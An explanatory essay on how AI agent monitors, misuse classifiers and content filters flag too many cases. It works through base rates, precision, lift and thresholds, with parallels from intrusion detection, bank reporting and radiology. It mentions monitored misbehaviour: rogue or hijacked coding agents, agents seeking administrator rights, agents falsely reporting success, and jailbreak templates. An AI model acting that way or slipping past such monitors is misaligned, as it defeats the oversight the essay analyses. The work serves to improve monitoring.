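# AI monitors that flag almost everything, and how enforcement comes to depend on human choice

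## What a flag tells you, and why it tells you less as more is flagged

Automated monitors are software systems that read the activity of AI agents, chatbot users or people posting online and flag cases that may break a rule. Companies use them because nobody could read all of that activity. A flagged case usually goes to a human reviewer, who may block an action, suspend an account or report someone to the authorities. Reviewers rely on the monitor to narrow down the cases. If it flags nearly everything, whoever chooses which flagged cases to pursue decides who faces a sanction.

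Security engineers ran into this in the 1990s with software that watched computer systems for intruders. Their arithmetic applies almost unchanged to language models and can be done by hand.

### From score to sanction

An agent trajectory monitor reads the full record of an AI agent's steps on a task: the messages it wrote, the tools it called (a shell, an email client, a payment service) and the results that came back. OpenAI runs such monitors on its own agents. The version Tarre described in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reviewed the tool use and the model's internal reasoning after each session ended, and sent suspicious cases to people. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long-running tasks later failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not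 captured. The company paused access to the model and restored it after adding monitoring of whole trajectories. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade, a series of stages that starts with probes on the model's internal activations and ends with a human response.

Misuse classifiers check what users ask a chatbot, what the model answers, or both. Content filters do a similar job on the posts, images and videos that people upload to online platforms.

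Cases go through much the same process whichever kind of monitor reads them. The monitor first gives the case a score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a suspicion score from 1 to 10, which the monitor assigns repeatedly as a conversation unfolds. When the score reaches a threshold, the monitor flags the case as a possible violation, which nobody has yet confirmed. Flagged cases wait in a queue, reviewers open some of them, and what they find may lead to a sanction. Some systems block immediately, without a reviewer.

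Pramod and colleagues treat the threshold as a way to match the monitor's sensitivity to review capacity, the number of flagged cases that people can examine properly in a given time. It is sensible to find out how many cases people can read before setting the threshold, but the software doesn't enforce this order, and a monitor keeps producing flags whether or not anyone opens them.

### Six numbers from one table

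Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 trajectories in a month, and 1,000 of them break a rule. The company's monitor flags 95% of the bad trajectories and 20% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 199,800 | 799,200 | 999,000 |
| Total | 200,750 | 799,250 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations, here 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. The flag rate is the share of all cases that the monitor flags, here 20.1%.

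The detection rate, which many papers call recall, comes from the top row alone. The monitor flags 950 of 1,000 violations and misses the other 50, so the detection rate is 95%. The false-positive rate comes from the row of harmless cases, where the monitor flags 199,800 of 999,000, or 20%.

The first column gives the precision. Of the 200,750 flagged cases, 950 are violations, so precision is 0.47%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate. Here it is 4.7, which means a flagged case is 4.7 times as likely to be a violation as a case picked at random.

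In this table, the monitor flags 95% of violations, but less than half of one percent of flagged trajectories are violations. The two figures are easy to confuse. A reviewer starts from a flagged trajectory, and the chance that it is bad is the second figure.

### Why rare violations make most flags false

Bayes' rule connects the two questions. In the notation of probability, with a vertical bar for "given",

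P(violation | flag) = P(flag | violation) × P(violation) ÷ P(flag)

or, in the words of the table,

precision = detection rate × base rate ÷ flag rate.

The flag rate itself has two parts, the true flags and the false ones:

flag rate = detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate).

When violations are rare, true positives add little to the flag rate, so it nearly equals the false-positive rate. Precision is then roughly the detection rate times the base rate, divided by the false-positive rate. An engineer can therefore usually improve precision more by reducing false positives than by improving detection. Raising detection from 70% to 95% improves precision by about a third, while cutting false positives to a tenth of their level can improve it nearly tenfold.

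*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this point to a field that had mostly focused on detection rates. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. The paper's example is a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records contain evidence of an intrusion attempt. One security officer, who also has other duties, responds to the alarms.

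Under those assumptions, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more believable detection rate of 70%, the share falls to 58%. In the later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson relaxed the requirement by assuming the officer would tolerate 100 false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about 2% of the perfect detector's alarms are real, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Researchers call that loss of attention alert fatigue.

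Axelsson assumed plausible numbers rather than measuring them, and he admitted that real figures were hard to get. But his conclusion does not depend heavily on them. If intrusions were ten times as common as he assumed, the tolerable false-positive rate would also rise tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. Most of the monitors that researchers have tested on AI agents still have false-positive rates far above that.

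*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports the calculation for one such family, detectors that look for agents controlled by an attacker's planted instructions. One of the paper's detectors, which combines the tools an agent called with simple features of its behavior, has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. At its threshold, it flags 77% of attacks and 19% of harmless sessions. On a test set made up half of attacks, those rates would give a precision of 80%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, precision falls to 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one, and if 0.1% are attacks, it falls to 0.4%.

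Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions involved. At the 2% attack rate, the same detector reaches 11.7% precision when all the harmless sessions are ordinary ones, but only 3.9% when they are all of a harder kind that it more often mistakes for attacks. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the harmless sessions used to measure it.

Using a stronger model in the monitor can help, but not on every benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. On recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, AlignmentCheck with the open model Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90% of compromised runs and 17% of benign ones, for a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. Switching to Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered detection slightly, to 88%, but cut false positives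 to 3.8% and raised precision to 32%. The advantage did not carry over to a second benchmark, where the Claude version flagged 31% of benign runs and had a precision of 5.4%.

Published test results rarely show any of this, since test sets need plenty of violations to be useful. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and that no evaluation varied the share. Because precision depends on that share, Pramod and colleagues avoid precision-based scores and report the detection rate at a false-positive rate below 10%. This allows a fairer comparison of monitors, but 10% is a high limit. At the table's 0.1% base rate, a monitor with perfect detection and 10% false positives would have a precision of 1%.

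Many flags are false even when violations are common. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from agent safety monitors in four benchmark settings concerned safe trajectories. If the monitors kept the same error rates on live traffic with a far smaller share of unsafe trajectories, a larger share of their alarms would be false.

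*PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict an agent's unethical action before the agent carries it out. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of the bad cases and reaches 70% precision at a base rate of 8%. No model in the evaluation met both conditions. By the formula above, a monitor that missed exactly 25% of the bad cases would need a false-positive rate under about 2.8% to reach 70% precision. The 8% base rate is also somewhat lenient. It is a rate of malicious user queries, which the benchmark uses as the nearest available proxy for the rate of misbehavior by models.

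### The ceiling on lift

Divide both sides of the precision formula by the base rate, and the base rate disappears from the right-hand side:

lift = detection rate ÷ flag rate.

Lift is the detection rate divided by the flag rate, and a detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the flag rate. If a monitor flags 1% of cases, a flagged case can be at most 100 times as likely as an average case to be a violation. The limit falls to 10 times at a flag rate of 10%, 2 times at 50%, and 1.25 times at 80%. Improving the model behind the monitor does not raise this limit unless it also lowers the flag rate.

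A monitor that flags everything has a lift of exactly 1. In a footnote to the first version of his paper, Axelsson illustrated the point by noting that if you call everything with a large red nose a clown, you will also call Rudolph the reindeer one, even though you will identify every clown.

One published agent monitor comes close to this extreme. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard made of 847 text patterns from security rule sets on 108 trajectories in which a coding agent went rogue and 108 in which an agent did the same kind of task faithfully. The guard flagged 86.1% of the rogue trajectories and 77.8% of the clean ones. Despite the high detection rate, its precision would be only 8.9% in a population where 8.1% of trajectories are rogue. The guard would flag 78% of that population, which limits the lift to at most 1.27, and the projected lift is about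 1.1. More than three quarters of the alerts fired on harmless code before any violation had happened, so even many of the correct flags were correct by luck.

A language-model judge in the same test flagged 95.4% of rogue trajectories and 5.6% of clean ones. At the 8.1% rate, its precision is 60% and its lift is about 7.4. Another guard, built on 23 categories of constraint, flagged 24.1% of the rogue trajectories and 25.0% of the clean ones. Its lift is slightly below 1, so a reviewer would have done as well without it.

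These projections may not match live deployment, though the comparison between the guards still holds. The false-positive rates come from clean trajectories that share their task with a rogue twin, and such trajectories may be more confusing than ordinary work. Felicia and colleagues set the 8.1% share when they built their larger test corpus, so it isn't a measurement from live use.

A low flag rate makes a high lift possible but doesn't guarantee it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares how well a small trained detector and a language-model judge catch agents that report success on tasks they have failed, when each flags 5% of trajectories. The highest possible lift at that rate is 20. The detector finds 51% of the false successes, a lift of about 10, while the judge finds 6%, a lift of 1.2, which is barely better than flagging at random.

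The clearest case of a monitor without lift is a rule that a developer wrote to catch agents trying to gain administrator rights. The rule looked for writes to system paths, commands run with elevated privileges and files that would survive a restart. On a public collection of recorded agent runs, it flagged 33 of 44 harmful episodes and 33 of 43 benign ones. Its precision was therefore 50%, while the base rate was 51% (44 of 87 episodes), so a flagged episode was no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. When the developer turned down the sensitivity, detection fell from 50.0% to 9.1%, and the gap between the two flag rates widened only from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points. In a separate check, the rule also flagged all 51 ordinary administrator commands.

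A sample of 87 episodes is too small to rule out a real difference of perhaps 16 points in the rule's favor. Still, the rule was plausibly picking up signs of struggle, which harmful and harmless agents both show. An honest agent stuck on a hard task also tries odd commands, reads system files and runs into permission errors.

A monitor can also flag everything in one part of its traffic. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports tests from early 2025 on commercial misuse classifiers. Most of them flagged every question placed inside a jailbreak template, which is wording meant to get around a model's safety training, even when the question was how to make hot chocolate. They often didn't flag a plain question about how to build a bomb. For those classifiers, the flag rate among jailbreak-style prompts was therefore 100% and the lift was exactly 1. An average over all traffic would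 have hidden this, because the classifiers did separate templates from plain questions, even though they didn't separate harmful questions from harmless ones.

But heavy flagging is not inevitable for language-model monitors. The same post cites Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which use fine-tuned language models and a written list of rules about harmful and harmless content. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, and on real user traffic they raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%.

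### What an unflagged case can still tell you

A monitor with a very high flag rate can still be useful for clearing the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose one flags 80% of the 1,000,000 trajectories and catches 990 of the 1,000 violations. Its 800,000 flags are nearly worthless as evidence of a violation, with a lift of 1.24. But the 200,000 unflagged trajectories contain only 10 violations, or 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. The company can let those through with little worry and focus on the rest. The monitor's clearing value is the share of violations it misses divided by the share of all cases it leaves unflagged. Here that is 1% divided by 20%, so an unflagged case is one twentieth as likely as the average case to be a violation.

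The absence of a flag is informative only if violations are rarer among unflagged cases than among all cases. Axelsson observed that in his installation the absence of an alarm is almost always right, whatever the detection rate. This would also be true of a broken detector that never sounded, because 99.998% of the records are harmless.

The administrator-rights rule left 21 episodes unflagged, and 11 of them (52%) were harmful. That is about the same rate as in the whole collection, so the lack of a flag was no evidence that an episode was safe. The 847-pattern guard does a little better. In the projected population, about 5.2% of its unflagged trajectories would be rogue, compared with 8.1% overall, but few security teams would accept that rate as a reason to let them through unchecked.

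### Five hundred reviews

The effect of lift is easier to see when review capacity is limited. The company from the earlier example, with 1,000,000 trajectories and 1,000 violations, now has enough staff for 500 careful reviews a month, and reviewers pick those cases at random from the flags. The broad monitor below is the one from the first table. The narrow monitor detects fewer violations but flags only 0.5% of harmless trajectories.

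| | No monitor | Broad monitor | Narrow monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | – | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | – | 0.5% × 40 = 20% | 0.5% |
| Flags | – | 200,750 | 5,795 |
| Precision | – | 0.47% | 13.8% |
| Lift | 1 | 4.7 | 138 |
| Violations found in 500 reviews | 0.5 | about 2 | about 69 |

A month of work turns up about two violations with the broad monitor and about 69 with the narrow one. With the broad monitor, there is also roughly a 9% chance of finding none. Yet the broad monitor has the better detection rate, so it would rank first in a safety report that listed only detection.

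The narrow monitor misses 200 violations and the broad one 50, but a flag that nobody opens has the same effect as a miss. A given violation has a 0.24% chance of being both flagged and reviewed under the broad monitor, compared with 6.9% under the narrow one. Reviewers would have to check about 169,000 of the broad monitor's flags to find more than 800 violations, the most they could find with the narrow monitor.

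The company could drop the reviewers and sanction every flagged case automatically. It would then punish about 210 harmless trajectories for each violation under the broad monitor, which few companies could defend, and about six under the narrow monitor. It could also have reviewers start with the highest scores instead of drawing cases at random. How much this helps depends on how well the scores separate violations from harmless trajectories among the flagged cases, and Yan and colleagues found true and false alarms mixed together throughout the monitors' score rankings.

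### Mostly false flags and mostly true flags

So far, most flags have been false because violations were rare and the monitor also flagged many harmless cases. But when nearly everyone breaks the rule, a monitor can flag nearly everything and be right nearly every time.

If the company forbids its agents to run any command outside the project folder, and 800,000 of the 1,000,000 trajectories break this rule at least once, mostly for mundane reasons, a perfect monitor flags exactly those 800,000. Its detection rate and precision are both 100% and its false-positive rate is zero, but its lift is only 1.25. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate, which is 1.25 when 80% of trajectories break the rule. The 500 reviews confirm 500 violations and leave the other 799,500 violating trajectories unreviewed. Each violating trajectory has a 1 in 1,600 chance of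 being reviewed.

Axelsson did not take this possibility seriously for intrusions, remarking that an installation where 30% or more of the activity was hostile would have a serious problem. He is surely right about break-ins. But violations of rules about everyday conduct can be that common, because people write these rules broadly and users or agents break them all day without much harm.

An operator can't tell from the flag rate which situation they are in, because 80% is compatible with both. They can't tell from benchmark precision either, because a monitor that flagged every sample would have 86% precision on a test set where 86% of samples are attacks. To find out, somebody has to check a random sample of flags from live traffic.

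The right remedy depends on whether most flags are true or false. When violations are rare and most flags are false, a better monitor helps a great deal, as the jump from 2 finds to 69 shows. If most flags are true, a better monitor changes almost nothing, so the operator has to narrow the rule, sort violations by seriousness, or accept that it will sanction a few people for something most people do.

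In both situations, the flag doesn't settle who is sanctioned. A reviewer facing 200,750 mostly false flags opens some and leaves the rest, and the violators among the unopened ones go free. A reviewer facing 800,000 true flags has discretion in the strict sense, the freedom to choose whether to act on a case that the written rule already covers. If the reviewer acts on only a few hundred, that is selective enforcement, in which some violators are sanctioned and others who did the same thing are not. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless, so the operator needs a policy for when to respond. Without one, enforcement depends on which cases the reviewers happen to open.

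## Why thresholds end up too low

A monitor can flag most of what it reads even when every decision behind it looked sensible. An operator decides how much worse a miss is than a false flag, how often to check each trajectory, how to word the policy, and which model should apply it. Any of these decisions can raise the flag rate, and their effects add up.

### When a miss costs more than a false flag

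Suppose a monitor estimates that a trajectory has probability p of being a violation. If the operator flags it and it is harmless, the flag wastes a reviewer's time or interrupts a user, at a cost of C_false. If the operator lets it through and it is a violation, the cost is C_miss. The expected cost of flagging is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of letting it through is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

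p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version that also accounts for the drawbacks and benefits of correct decisions. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%, so the operator should flag a trajectory that is 98% likely to be harmless. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls just below 0.1%, which is the base rate at the example company in the previous section. The operator should then flag even a trajectory about which the monitor provides no information.

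The right threshold also depends on how bad the violation would be. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card charge. Refusing a fraudulent charge gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate charge earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 charge if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $100 charge only if it is above about 15%. An operator who sets a single threshold based on the worst possible harm applies the same low threshold to trivial violations.

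The formula also uses a fixed value for the harm a false flag does. When reviewers can't read every flag, each new one lowers the chance that somebody reads the others. The narrow monitor in the earlier example produced 5,795 flags, of which 800 were violations, and 500 random reviews found about 69 of them. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold and gains 10,000 more flags, each with a 2% chance of being a violation. Every new flag passes the 50-to-1 test, and 200 of them are the violations that the monitor used to miss. The detection rate rises from 80% to 100%, but 500 random reviews now find about 32 violations instead of about 69.

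If reviewers pick flags at random and can't finish the queue, adding a flag helps only if it is more likely to be a violation than the average flag already in the queue. In this example, the average flag has a 13.8% chance of being a violation, about seven times the threshold in the formula.

### Many checks on one trajectory

Some monitors judge a trajectory after every step, so that they can stop an agent before it does damage. Each check is another chance for a false flag. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a harmless trajectory of 200 steps has a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of passing every check. The monitor therefore flags about 87% of such trajectories. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step.

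False positives accumulate across detectors in the same way when any one detector can flag a case. Ten independent detectors that each flag 5% of harmless trajectories will together flag about 40% of them. A security team that adds a detector after every incident and never retires one will see its flag rate climb, even though no detector has become worse.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A model that finds one step odd will probably find the next one odd too, so the combined rate is lower than the formula gives, though it can still be very high after only a few steps. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested auditor models on teams of agents that solved mathematics, coding and research tasks. After every turn, the auditor read the run so far and either let it continue or raised an alarm. A safe run counted as falsely flagged if the auditor raised any alarm during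 it. Runs in the collection averaged 11.5 turns.

| Auditor | Safe runs falsely flagged | Implied rate per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | about 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | about 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | about 5% |
| Auditor trained for the task | 2.4% | about 0.2% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it assumes independent errors and runs of average length. A run counted as "safe" if it succeeded without a mistake that could have made it fail, so the auditors were looking for such mistakes rather than misconduct.

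The trained auditor is a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues trained it on pairs of partial runs that differed by a single turn, the one containing the decisive mistake. It also located the mistake in 59.5% of failed runs, compared with 54.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its low false-alarm rate did not come from raising fewer alarms on bad runs. However, its training and test runs came from the same collection, and the paper's outside benchmark contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per turn would flag about a third of harmless 200-turn runs.

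An operator can avoid too many false alarms by setting the threshold for whole runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers, which are models that estimate after each action how likely an agent is to succeed. In one test on a question-answering benchmark, a simple rule stopped a run if the estimate ever fell below 40%. The rule was meant to stop at most 40% of the runs that would have succeeded, but it stopped 60% of them.

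The remedy is to record the highest suspicion score that each known good run reaches, then set the threshold so that only the permitted share of good runs exceeds it. With the same verifier, this cut false alarms to 12%, but it also cut the share of bad runs caught from 84% to 36%. Sadhuka and colleagues then added a model that learns how the scores of good and bad runs develop over time. That version stopped 78% of the bad runs, close to the original 84%, and 31% of the good ones, which was within the limit on false alarms.

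### Policies that ordinary work falls under

A broadly worded policy can raise the flag rate even if the threshold stays the same. Yan and colleagues blame false alarms from agent monitors partly on permissive thresholds and partly on "overly inclusive safety criteria" that also catch borderline cases. In the four benchmark settings mentioned earlier, 239 of 510 alarms were false.

On a larger outside benchmark, only 638 of 4,054 alarms (16%) were false, though the monitors had not improved. One of them, Granite Guardian, appeared in both tests. In the first, 58% of its alarms were false, compared with 26% in the second, probably because the second contained more unsafe behavior. These percentages are shares of alarms, not false-positive rates.

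The results by type of risk suggest that wording matters. Alarms about unsafe information or misinformation were false in 329 of 606 cases, or 54%. The rate was about 9% for both physical harm (39 of 439) and harmful or vulnerable code (62 of 716). The misinformation category produced about 15% of all alarms but more than half of the false ones. It is easier to argue that a statement might mislead somebody than that an action might injure them. But the categories may also have differed in how many trajectories were really unsafe, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

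Policy writers have a good reason to choose broad wording, because people can learn from a precise rule how to stay just outside it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and money launderers responded by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. In 1996 the United States also began requiring banks to report any activity they consider suspicious. Takáts (2006) writes in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that "suspicious" is vague on purpose, so that launderers can't rely on simple rules to avoid detection.

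The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A ban on reading data that a task doesn't need is harder to get around than a list of forbidden folders. But an agent that lists a whole directory to find one file arguably breaks the ban, and agents do things like this constantly.

### Blame for misses and none for false flags

Vague rules leave banks unsure what to report, and regulators fine them for failing to report laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. People who run AI monitors are often in a similar position. A missed attack can become a public scandal that somebody is blamed for, while a false flag usually only wastes some of a reviewer's or user's time.

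In Takáts's model, a transaction is either laundering or, more likely, legitimate. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it a high or low signal. A high signal means laundering is more likely, but not certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which costs money. A report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government sees only whether the bank filed one. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if investigators find laundering that the bank didn't report.

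When fines are very low, the bank doesn't monitor. When they are moderate, it monitors and reports only the high signals, which is the best outcome for society. When they are very high, it reports every transaction. The government then learns nothing from a report, and it prosecutes the same share of laundering as it would if the bank did no monitoring. Society is worse off than with no fines, because it also pays for the monitoring and the paperwork.

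The tipping point comes from the bank's choice when the signal is low. It reports anyway once the fine exceeds

reporting cost ÷ (probability that a low-signal transaction is laundering × probability that investigators uncover it).

Suppose a report costs $100, one low-signal transaction in 10,000 is laundering, and investigators uncover 5% of those. Any fine above $20 million then makes the bank report everything. Takáts cites real fines of $24 million to $50 million, although regulators base them on a bank's procedures as a whole, so the comparison is loose. With a software monitor, an extra flag is almost no burden to the team that sets the threshold. The tipping point is therefore close to zero, and even mild blame for misses may be enough to make the team flag everything. Unlike a bank, a monitor can pass on its score with each flag, which preserves some information if the scores are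 any good.

Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank account for the attention its report takes from other reports, which it otherwise ignores. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Governments investigate serious crimes harder, so an unreported transaction is more likely to be discovered. A smaller fine then gives the bank the same incentive.

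The US record fits the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Estimates of the amount of money laundered stayed roughly flat, yet prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US agency that collects the reports, complained in 2005 that institutions were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

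These are a few years of national totals, and prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of September 2001. However, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used more detailed data from Italy to compare banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful reports, at least at the level Italian inspectors applied. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which fines do harm only above the tipping point. Regulators may also have aims other than accuracy. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, found in a theoretical model that more accurate reporting can weaken deterrence.

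American institutions have kept filing more suspicious activity reports, submitting a record 4.1 million in 2025, up 8% in a year, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). People still disagree about the reports' value. Nearly 80% of criminal investigations by the US tax agency had a main subject linked to such a report, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system, points out that only 11.7% of the agency's investigations began with one.

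Both figures can be right. Investigators who already have a name can search millions of reports for it, so the size of the archive hardly matters. Excessive reporting does harm when investigators need the reports to decide whom to look at first, and reviewers need a monitor's flags for the same purpose.

### Language-model judges that lean toward rejection

Many monitors now consist of a language model with a written policy, and some models reject too readily regardless of what the operator intends. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) told five models that another assistant's restaurant recommendations were sometimes wrong, and asked them to accept or reject each one. Each of the 19 tasks included a list of candidate restaurants, excerpts from real Yelp reviews, and a request with several requirements, such as price and service. In half the cases the recommended restaurant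 met every requirement. In the other half it failed exactly one, and the model could always see an excerpt that revealed the problem.

The researchers then varied the assistant's account of its own work. Some checkers saw no account, while others saw a four-step summary, a longer walkthrough of each requirement, or a walkthrough with an added claim to have double-checked one particular requirement. That claim was false when the recommendation was bad. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. They ran every combination three times and analyzed 4,551 judgments.

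A confident account made the checkers more suspicious. When the excerpts carried no names, adding a detailed account cut misses from 1.4% to 0% and raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. By the standard measure of sensitivity, the checkers were about as good as before at telling sound recommendations from bad ones, but they rejected on weaker grounds, which has the same effect as lowering a threshold.

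For Qwen3-Next-80B, false alarms rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the longest one, but for two versions of Claude Opus they rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so an operator could not have used confidence to filter out its mistakes.

With the longest account, naming the restaurant on each excerpt reduced false alarms from 96% to 65% for Qwen, from 75% to 54% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B. Without names, about 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the checker couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. With names, that explanation disappeared, but false alarms from these three models still rose with the length of the account, from 5% to 30% for Gemma. In about half of the remaining false alarms,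 the checker rejected a good recommendation because the reviews didn't confirm every requirement.

Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worth its extra false alarms only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That assumes equal numbers of good and bad recommendations. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as bad.

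Restaurant recommendations differ greatly from agent trajectories, and 19 tasks is a small sample. Still, agents often state in their trajectories what they have checked, so a judge that reads them may well show the same tendency. Operators can easily copy the labelling remedy by making sure that every log excerpt shows which tool, file or user it concerns.

### When a low threshold is right

A low threshold makes sense when a violation would cause irreversible harm, such as the loss of the only copy of a database. Missing such a violation may realistically be 50 or even 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. But the flag has to arrive before the action and either stop it or reach a reviewer who can. A monitor that reads finished sessions can't prevent irreversible harm in those sessions, however low its threshold. False flags must also cause little disruption, for instance because the agent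 pauses only briefly and a person can release it.

A new model is another good reason to set a low threshold. Nobody yet knows how often it misbehaves or how the monitor will score its misbehavior, and reading many flags is one way to find out. A limited release keeps the number of flags manageable. If a new model completes 2,000 trajectories in its first month and the monitor flags 20% of them, the example company's reviewers can easily read all 400 flags. At 1,000,000 trajectories, the same threshold produces about 200,000 flags. The operator should therefore raise the threshold as traffic grows, using what the early reviews reveal.

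The risk of unknown attacks is a weaker reason to lower the threshold than it seems, because lowering it helps only if those attacks score at least somewhat higher than harmless work. If the monitor can't distinguish the two, raising the flag rate from 1% to 20% catches about 20% of the new attacks, no more than a random sample of the same size would.

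## How reviewers behave when most flags are harmless

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers recognize every violation they open, so 500 reviews of the narrow monitor's flags would find about 69 violations. If reviewers recognized only 13.6% of those violations, they would find about nine. The 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports an experiment in which most people approved a dangerous command that an AI agent appeared to be asking to run.

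### Tiredness, distrust and rarity

People who work with alarms usually attribute such lapses to alert fatigue, a term that Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out is poorly defined. Their paper, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separates overload, from the amount and complexity of the work, from desensitization, caused by seeing the same alert repeatedly. Research on visual search adds another cause, the rarity of the target.

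People tire over a working day even if every alert is justified. At one children's hospital, nurses took 15% longer to respond to monitor alarms with each hour of their shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. At that rate, a nurse would take about three times as long to respond after eight hours as at the start.

Experience with false alarms can make reviewers distrust alerts even when they aren't tired. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* cites psychology experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms, or respond more slowly, when many were false. Distrust may even reduce fatigue. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't rely on the record system's poor alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved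 there".

Rarity itself also makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. Reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

### Cancers that experts missed and then found

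Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the prevalence effect in experts' daily work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at a city hospital. These cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

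The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% in the later session, where half the cases had cancer. In that session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the radiologists did better when they read 100 mammograms in a row, which is hard work. When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. The false positive rate was also lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, though that difference could be chance. In effect, the radiologists had raised their own threshold there. An operator who lowers a monitor's threshold may therefore prevent fewer misses than expected, because the extra harmless cases lead reviewers to raise theirs.

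The clinic and the study session differed in more than the share of cancers, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation, at least, should have narrowed the gap, because the radiologists in the clinic believed they were reading images of real patients.

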